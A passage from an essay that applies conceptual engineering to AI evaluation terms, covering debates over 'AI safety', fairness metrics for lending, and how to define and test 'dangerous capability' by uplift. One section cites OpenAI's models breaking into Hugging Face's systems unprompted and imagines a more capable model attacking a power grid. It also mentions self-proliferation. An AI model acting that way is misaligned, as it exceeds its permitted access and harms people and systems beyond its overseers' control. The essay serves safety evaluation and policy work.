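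The philosopher Herman Cappelen agrees in *Conceptual Engineering, Topics, Metasemantics, and Lack of Control* that a topic can survive a change in what a word covers, but he denies that this is because the word's function stays constant. People may revise a word because they want it to do a different job. The function of "family" can change somewhat while people go on talking about families. He argues that a topic is held together by its history, in which each stage grows out of earlier ones. Whether two people are discussing the same topic also depends partly on how they settle that question between themselves and on the interests of whoever is interpreting them.

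Belleri finds both accounts hard to apply. She imagines a journalist who reads two reports that a prisoner was tortured. One uses a United Nations definition, which covers severe physical or mental suffering inflicted to obtain information or to punish. The other uses a US Department of Justice definition, which requires pain as severe as that of death, organ failure or permanent damage to an important bodily function. If the prisoner suffered organ failure, both reports are true and seem to agree, but they would have contradicted each other if he had suffered severely without such an injury. Belleri thinks there is no definite answer to whether the reports share a topic. A term's function is no easier to identify. One could say that people have always used "family" to keep track of domestic life, or that they once used it to keep track of domestic life organised around heterosexual marriage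 and now use it for something else.

These problems are serious for a general theory, but they only partly affect evaluation terms because safety policies state what the terms are for. If a policy requires stronger security once a model has a certain capability, one function of the term is to trigger that requirement, and readers can check whether a new definition still triggers it at the right time. Cappelen's point still applies, since a company can change the function along with the definition, as Anthropic did when it attached weaker consequences to its thresholds in February 2026. Readers can then use a public record of revisions to trace the current term back to the old one, even if its function has changed.

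How much continuity people need also depends on what they are doing. McPherson and Plunkett (2024) treat talk of "topic continuity" as a tool that helps inquirers coordinate, and think the considerations behind it matter more in some contexts than in others. In *Sameness of Subject Matter in Conceptual Amelioration*, Mamin (2025) argues that some revisions need an especially strict kind of continuity. For example, a company that has promised to delay a model with a given capability can't keep the promise by redefining the capability. But researchers who announce at the start of a project that they may revise the meaning of "deception" as they learn more don't mislead anyone by doing so.

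### What the concept of AI safety is for

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply conceptual engineering to the term "AI safety". They want a concept that explains what unites the research everyone counts as AI safety and that helps reduce the harm AI systems cause. They defend a broad definition, on which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems.

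Many people in the field would accept this if asked. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini use Haslanger's distinction between the concept people think they are using and the one that guides what they do. They argue that, in practice, researchers often reserve "AI safety" for catastrophes that future systems might cause, or treat it as a branch of safety engineering, which makes work on bias, privacy or misinformation seem marginal. The distinction also applies to evaluation terms. If a company defines dangerous capabilities broadly in its policy but tests only for help with weapons, its tests show that it works with the narrower concept.

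Their argument about what unites the field is persuasive. Much of the technical work, such as making models robust against hostile inputs or finding out how they work inside, applies to small harms as well as large ones. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. A definition limited to catastrophes would divide this work, and one limited to engineering would exclude philosophical arguments about whether intelligent agents tend to seek power. The broad definition still excludes research that need not aim at reducing harm, such as work on whether an AI system has legitimate authority over people or on how AI could improve political representation.

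The argument about reducing harm is weaker. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities, one for each definition. In the community with the broad definition, people rank projects by how much harm they expect each to prevent, and policymakers consult whoever knows most about preventing harm. Such a community would do well whatever it called itself. Harding and Kirk-Giannini need to show that a broader name would lead real funders and researchers to rank projects this way. Funders and researchers might instead favour work on harms that are easy to study now, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves observe that research on existing systems is easier to carry out and assess. Specialised fields can also be useful because they leave things out, and few people would expect cancer research to save more lives if it also had to cover heart disease.

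They anticipate a related worry, that the broad definition would draw effort away from preventing catastrophes. They answer that this work would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it prevented the most harm. This is true of their imaginary community, but it assumes that people can compare, for example, a small chance of a global disaster with widespread discrimination today, and the definition includes no method for doing so.

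### From fairness to a number

*Measuring the right thing* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2025) sets out two steps for justifying a particular metric, a task closer to the evaluator's. The first is to ask why it is valuable to have a concept such as fairness, and to choose the interpretation, or "conception", that best serves this purpose in the setting at hand. The second is to break the conception down into things that can be measured and defend the weight given to each.

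The main example is a bank that uses AI to decide on loans. Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each, 80 people in group A and 40 in group B would repay, and the bank can identify them. If it lends only to them, it approves 80 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B. To approve 60 percent of each group, it would have to refuse 20 people in group A who would have repaid and lend to 20 people in group B who would default. One measure of fairness compares approval rates, and another compares false positives, meaning loans to people who would default. The bank can improve on one measure only by doing worse on the other.

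Buijsman and Veluwenkamp choose between fairness metrics using John Rawls's principle that social and economic inequalities must benefit the worst-off. On this view, a bank should focus on the error that most harms the disadvantaged group. In simulations of lending, false positives did the most harm, because a default can leave people considerably worse off than a refusal. The bank should therefore compare false positives across groups. In medical diagnosis, the worst error may well be a missed illness, and the same conception of fairness would then favour a different metric.

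However, the result depends on the case for Rawls, and Buijsman and Veluwenkamp admit that the work they draw on does not defend this choice. In insurance, different conceptions of fairness lead to different premiums. If fairness means that everyone shares all risks equally, everyone should pay the same premium. If it means that people who face similar risks share the costs, young drivers should pay more than older ones because they have more accidents. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest that the purpose of fairness is to promote social harmony and trust, but supporters of either scheme could claim that theirs does this. The method makes the value judgement visible without settling it, and they advise assessors to say which conception they have adopted and why.

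A good division of a concept follows some regularity in the world. Nobody would learn anything from splitting justice into "a-justice", for decisions whose names begin with the letters A to M, and "b-justice" for the rest. By this standard, separating copyright from the other items in HarmBench is reasonable, since memorisation plausibly explains why models score differently on the copyright items.

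### Four checks

These debates suggest four checks for a redefined evaluation term:

1. It agrees with the old term on cases that nobody disputes.
2. It still supports the decisions that people used the old term to make.
3. It departs from old usage only for a stated reason.
4. Evidence from outside its own test can show that it is wrong.

The requirement that a definition agree with the original term on undisputed cases comes from Carnap's requirement of similarity. It guards against definitions that miss things the term covered or count things it never covered. Evaluators should write down the clear cases before they write the definition, because otherwise they can pick cases that fit it. The list also needs clear negatives, because a definition of "dangerous capability" that covered every chess program would be as bad as one that covered nothing.

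The check on decisions draws on Quine and Haslanger, and protects people from drawing false conclusions from the term. Defining "dangerous capability" as a pass mark on a virology quiz fails this check, because a government could not tell from the result whether a model was safe to release.

Biologists could state their reason for no longer classifying whales as fish. Stating the reason for a redefinition helps prevent false conclusions, especially about change over time, because readers who know what changed will not treat old and new verdicts as comparable. It also lets readers see what was left out deliberately. In July 2026, Anthropic ruled that AI which only offsets a slowdown in research would not meet its threshold, and it explained why, so outsiders could disagree with its reasoning. But it gave no reason for removing radiological and nuclear risks from its policy.

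The last check has no exact counterpart among Carnap's requirements. It protects against errors that nobody noticed when writing the definition, both cases it misses and cases it wrongly counts. Haslanger uses an example from Stephen Yablo in which someone tries to fix the length of the metre by pointing to a stick. Unknown to everyone, the stick is a millionth of an inch long and gives off rays that make it look much bigger. Anyone who discovered this would conclude that the stick was a bad standard, not that a metre is a millionth of an inch. Evaluators likewise need to be able to conclude that a test is a bad standard for the term it was meant to define.

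The list omits exactness and simplicity because they make a definition easier to apply but don't ensure that it keeps the term's meaning. A pass mark on a single quiz, for example, is exact and simple but can still lose that meaning. A definition can also pass the checks and have other faults, such as relying on a measure that companies can easily game.

There may be a good reason to reclassify a case that nobody disputed. In science this often does no harm, since biologists and fishmongers can each keep their own concept of fish. But under a policy, everyone usually has to use the same definition. Evaluators should therefore count it as a failure when a test reclassifies an undisputed case, unless the people who rely on the term accept the reason.

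### Testing a new "dangerous capability"

Suppose evaluators define a dangerous capability by specifying a harm, a group of people, a baseline, and the minimum uplift towards the harm that a model must give those people over the baseline. For example, a capability might count as dangerous if it makes an individual with an undergraduate science degree at least 5 percentage points more likely to succeed in causing a pandemic than they would be with the tools of 2023.

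A model that would enable a third of such people to make and release a pandemic virus, when almost none could have done it in 2023, has a dangerous capability under both the ordinary meaning and the new definition. A model that only explains how viruses copy themselves has none under either. The new definition therefore supports the same decisions as the ordinary meaning, since the first model needs strong safeguards and the second does not.

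The definition differs from older usage in one respect. Shevlane and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a model is highly dangerous if its capabilities are enough to cause extreme harm, regardless of what other tools can do. Under the new definition, an ability counts only if it makes such harm more likely than it already is at the baseline. The stated reason is that evaluators want to know what the model changes. That is a good reason if the baseline is fixed, but a poor one if the baseline rises with every competitor's release.

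Defining "dangerous capability" as uplift towards real harm also lets outside evidence count against a test's verdict. If the term meant a fourfold gain in novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks, a company could have dismissed the laboratory trial in which AI made much less difference. Under the uplift definition, both studies are evidence about the same thing, and the gap between them is a reason to doubt what the computer tasks show. The evidence will always be indirect, however, because nobody can compare an estimate of uplift with a series of actual pandemics.

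A model that speeds up people who might have succeeded anyway is a borderline case. Suppose that without the model, a well-funded team would have a 10 percent chance of making a new weapon within five years and a 60 percent chance within fifteen. With the model, the team's chances are 60 percent and 65 percent. The uplift is 50 points over five years but only 5 over fifteen. If the limit for such teams were 10 points, the model would have a dangerous capability over the shorter period but not over the longer one.

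People who use the word in its ordinary sense might well hesitate here too, so the definition doesn't conflict with settled usage. But it is incomplete because it doesn't specify the period over which evaluators should measure the chance of harm. Evaluators need to choose a period and justify it. Five years would make sense if governments could use the extra ten years to prepare vaccines or other defences, since a delay would then be very valuable.

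The definition fails when a model causes harm that no human user intended. Nobody had asked OpenAI's models to break into Hugging Face's systems, and a much more capable model might do something similar to a power grid. Almost everyone would call that ability dangerous, and the 2023 list already included self-proliferation. But under the new definition the model would have no dangerous capability, because it would have given no attacker any uplift.

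Counting the developer as the person who receives the uplift would fit the definition's wording, since the developer would not have damaged the grid without the model, but it would defeat the definition's purpose. Uplift trials compare what people can achieve when they try to do something, and here nobody is trying to damage the grid. This reading would also suggest the wrong safeguards, because identity checks and filters on harmful requests help against malicious users but do little to contain a model that acts without being asked.

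The definition therefore fails the checks on undisputed cases and on decisions, and needs a second condition. A model could also count as having a dangerous capability if it would have at least a stated chance of causing the stated harm when it acted without human direction and its actions were aimed at that harm. This condition concerns capability because it assumes the aim. How likely the model is to aim at such harm is a question of propensity and requires other evidence.

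The repaired definition is less simple, and it covers two rather different things, misuse and independent action. These differ in who acts and in which safeguards work, which is a good case for separating them by Buijsman and Veluwenkamp's standard. Evaluators should report the two results separately. A policy can still use "dangerous capability" for both, since either one is a reason to strengthen protections before release.

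### Who should settle the rest?

Evidence can show that a model raises the chance of a disaster by 5 percentage points, but not whether that increase is too much. Someone has to decide how large a harm must be to count, how much extra risk to accept and over what period, and whose safety to consider.

Experts have the best claim to fill in the factual parts of a definition. A virologist is more likely than a legislator to know which step in making a weapon most people fail at. Experts sometimes settle the whole definition, as astronomers did by voting on "planet", which seems fair because the word was mainly for their own use. But a virologist has no special authority over how much risk other people should bear. Some methods for assessing AI gather experts from many disciplines to turn values into metrics, but Buijsman and Veluwenkamp observe that it remains unclear what those experts should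 base their choices on.

The choice of experts can also depend on the definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that how people draw a field's boundaries influences whom policymakers consult. If "dangerous" covers only weapons, governments will ask weapons specialists, who are unlikely to say that the term should cover anything else.

The people who would suffer the harm have a claim to a say in the definition because they bear the risk and often receive the benefits of a useful model. They may also notice cases that the experts missed. In Haslanger's account of marriage, same-sex couples were living as married people before the law recognised them, and this put pressure on legal and religious definitions that had excluded them. Similarly, people targeted by AI-written fraud may see a danger that a list of weapons leaves out. But the public has no single opinion about a 5-point increase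 in risk, and survey results may depend on how the question is explained.

Regulators can settle such disagreements by requiring every company to define dangerous capability by the same harm, baseline and limit. Otherwise, two companies could each truthfully report that their models have no dangerous capability while meaning different things. Regulators can also demand the evidence and publish reasons that courts and voters can challenge. But they are often slow, depend on companies for information, and answer to one country, while a pandemic would cross borders. Governments can also have their own interest in a narrow definition. The US Department of Justice, for example, defined torture narrowly in a 2002 memo on how far interrogators could lawfully go.

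Companies know their models best, but a company that sets its own limit can pick one its next product will stay below. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp compare a badly chosen metric to greenwashing, in which a firm publishes only the environmental figures that make it look good.

It makes most sense for specialists to estimate a model's uplift and how sure they are of it, and for regulators to set the acceptable level of risk after hearing from the people who would bear it. Where no regulator has done so, companies will keep setting the limit themselves. They should at least publish the estimated uplift along with whether the model passed, so that anyone who would have set the limit at 2 points instead of 5 can see whether it would still have passed.
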